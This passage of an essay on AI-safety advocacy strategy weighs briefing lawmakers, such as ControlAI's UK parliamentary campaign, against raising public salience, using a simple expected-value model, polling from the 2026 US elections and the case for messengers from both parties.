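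Britain has had a large and fairly well-documented campaign aimed at lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026 for ControlAI, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. When she first showed some MPs and staff a statement that calls for binding regulation and mentions the risk of extinction, they told her that nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. By the end of that period, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed it.

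The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues and recruitment sped up. Lawmakers seem to take cues from one another, and a campaigner should count that influence as part of $d$.

But signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign's recruitment rate and staffing with those of similar campaigns. This helps estimate the resources needed to get a signature, but not the signature's value. About a fifth of the people García Martínez briefed sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and had no vote at Westminster. ControlAI claims to have proven that engaging democratic institutions directly works, but it lists turning the momentum into concrete policy as a task for 2026.

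### When elites change their minds

Politicians can reverse their predecessors' policies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act among the successes of people who worked quietly inside institutions. Trump has since revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the Act.

Strong cues make a reversal worse, because the politician's followers may reverse too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the senator later changes sides and does as much harm as she would have done good. Her expected effect is then

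$$0.7 \times (d + cp) - 0.3 \times (d + cp) = 0.4 \times (d + cp)$$

In the strong-cue example, the figure for persuading elites falls from 4.2 to about 1.7, well below the 4 for the public campaign. In the weak-cue example it falls less, from 1.4 to about 0.6. The comparison assumes that the change in public opinion would last, which is also doubtful.

Politicians may also announce a change of position without fully acting on it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" before he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state kept issuing some permits until an advocacy group noticed and the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott's opponent, who went on to win, called the pause one "in name only".

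Abbott moved as the backlash grew, which suggests a problem with persuading elites first. If politicians take their positions from what they think voters want, persuading them about the technology may not change what they do. Leicht's own example of a recent political victory is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. By his account, the public moved the elites in that case, because senators believed that ordinary people really opposed the moratorium.

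ControlAI's campaign also had help from the public. García Martínez says more and more constituents used the organisation's email tool to contact their MPs, which made the subject more salient in Parliament. She also mentions deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Her results therefore can't show how well briefings work without pressure from voters.

In the model, all this affects $d$. Suppose the senator would add 5 points to the law's chances if she acted on her new opinion. She may have a 20% chance of acting if she thinks her voters would punish her, which makes $d$ equal to 1, and an 80% chance if she thinks they agree with her, which makes it 4. Since politicians often misjudge the public, a reliable poll of her state could be worth more than a second briefing about AI, and it would cost very little.

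### Starting with the public

Most people who want to start with the public accept that voters already favour regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered in its poll. But the issue lacks salience. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, Wilson writes that AI safety has public support but isn't a priority, and that only a mass movement can make governments act.

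Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws shows that public agreement can achieve little by itself. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, note that he signed it even though more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. They complain that few leaders have taken a strong stand and urge organisers and state officials to mobilise voters beyond local fights over data centres.

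Salience can matter more than further agreement. Suppose 70% of voters support the licensing law, and 2% of those supporters would vote against a senator who opposed it. Opposing it would lose her 1.4% of voters. Persuading another 5% of voters to support the law, if they give it the same low priority, would raise that loss only to 1.5%. If the campaign instead raises the share of supporters who would vote on the issue from 2% to 5%, she would lose 3.5%. That makes $p$ larger, which also makes elite cues more valuable, because her endorsement is worth $d + cp$.

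The November 2026 elections left it unclear how salient AI had become. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But in NBC News' exit poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report. The difference probably comes mostly from how the questions were asked. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call all of them crucial, while Cygnal's respondents seem to have chosen among issues. Voting is closer to choosing among issues, so a senator should probably give more weight to the 1%, though in a close race even 1% of voters could decide whether she keeps her seat.

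Cygnal's respondents also placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. They wanted action on AI, but hardly any voted because of it.

Campaigners disagree on how to make people care more. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that mobilising people around everyday harms would create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce larger risks. Sherman similarly told Transformer that campaigners should approach people worried about their children or a nearby data centre, because these "side roads" can lead them to concern about extinction. Wilson tried explaining the catastrophic risk directly. He had 100 Americans read about it for an average of three minutes, and 79% said they had become more concerned.

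The pilot had no comparison group, and the wording of its question encouraged people to say yes. Recruiting 80 of the participants cost $125.71, or about $1.57 each. At that price, getting 10 million voters to read for three minutes would cost almost $16 million, and nothing in the study suggests that they would then base their votes on AI.

### Whether agreement would survive a fight

Voters who have given an issue little thought may change their minds once the other side campaigns. If opponents win back 4 of the 5 points that the public campaign gained, $p$ falls from 4 to 0.8. The senator is then the better choice before counting costs, even in the weak-cue example.

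Opposition to data centres seems fairly robust. Mills reports that when Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, told focus groups that data centres help to power GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that both already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. Opponents of slowing down AI development have a stronger argument, since people in POLITICO's September poll were divided over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. A campaigner who cites the broad agreement should check whether it holds after people hear about China.

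The public may also stay concerned but demand policies that don't help. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* argues that once an issue becomes highly salient, politicians fit it to the causes they already have. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI safety after years of attacking corporate power. Leicht thinks their wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, and that their bill is too imprecise to make AI safer. If he is right, a campaign could raise a bill's chance of passing without making AI safer, and the model would miss this because it counts any licensing law as a success.

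Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, disagrees. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. On this view, staying out of popular politics wouldn't keep AI off the agenda, and would let people with other concerns write the law. AI was already becoming an election issue when McCoy said this in spring 2026, which strengthens his argument. Leicht concedes that some issues will become salient whatever anyone does, and recommends preparing good policies for politicians to pick up when that happens.

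He also thinks salience can help stop laws. The moratorium's opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and they only needed to agree that they disliked it. They have had more trouble agreeing on what Congress should pass instead. After the November elections, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One called for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release, Mills reports. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, admitted he didn't think there was yet a robust set of policies to offer workers who fear for their jobs.

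So the better target depends partly on the aim. Widespread but vague opposition can be enough to kill a bill, which makes $p$ large. A licensing law needs someone to decide which models it covers and who inspects them, and voters can't supply those details, so $d$ matters more. It also needs 60 Senate votes, as a Leading the Future spokesman noted in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, so a determined minority can block it.

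Leicht acknowledges that leaving such laws to elites delays the public's say, but he argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. That is harder to accept if voters can't undo the result, as may be the case with a decision to build superintelligence.

### Both, with messengers from both parties

Some advocates try to persuade elites and the public at the same time. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, explains that ControlAI gets the attention of the public with advertisements and of politicians with cold emails, and then informs both. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, points to the British abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament while building popular support. They needed 20 years to end the slave trade and almost 30 more to abolish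 slavery. Transformer notes that this would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

Anyone doing both in the United States has to decide who should speak to the public. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the movement must avoid the partisan split over climate change "at all costs". Recruiting messengers from both parties is the obvious precaution, and the model suggests it could also help in other ways.

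Suppose each party's messenger has an effect of 0.8 on her own party's voters and −0.3 on the other's, and that the parties are equally large. One messenger alone gives a $c$ of 0.25. If the second messenger's effects add to the first's, $c$ is 0.5. But voters may stop reacting against the other party's messenger once their own says the same thing. In that case $c$ rises to 0.8, so the second messenger adds 0.55, more than twice as much as the first. A campaign that already has a prominent Democrat should then be willing to pay considerably more to recruit a Republican than another Democrat.

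This was easier in Britain. García Martínez expected her meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel different, but found that whether a politician had a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology mattered more than party. She also warns against changing the message to please one side, because people compare what they were told.

American Democrats have begun to claim AI as their issue. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said after the elections that the new majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The more often Republicans hear about AI from politicians like Casar, the harder it will be for a Republican senator to say the same thing.

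There is still an audience for one. At the event Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in areas that voted to restrict data centres. Public First has also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. But a voter who wants to keep a data centre out of her town may have no opinion about testing AI models, and Maloy would have to persuade her that the two issues are connected.

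The choice of allies could make recruiting Republicans harder. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes going to town halls, unions, churches and movements like No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. No Kings could bring large crowds quickly, but a Republican politician would find it hard to appear alongside it. Churches have members from both parties, and Pope Leo's unsigned statement on AI was the most popular in Toscano and Stone's survey.
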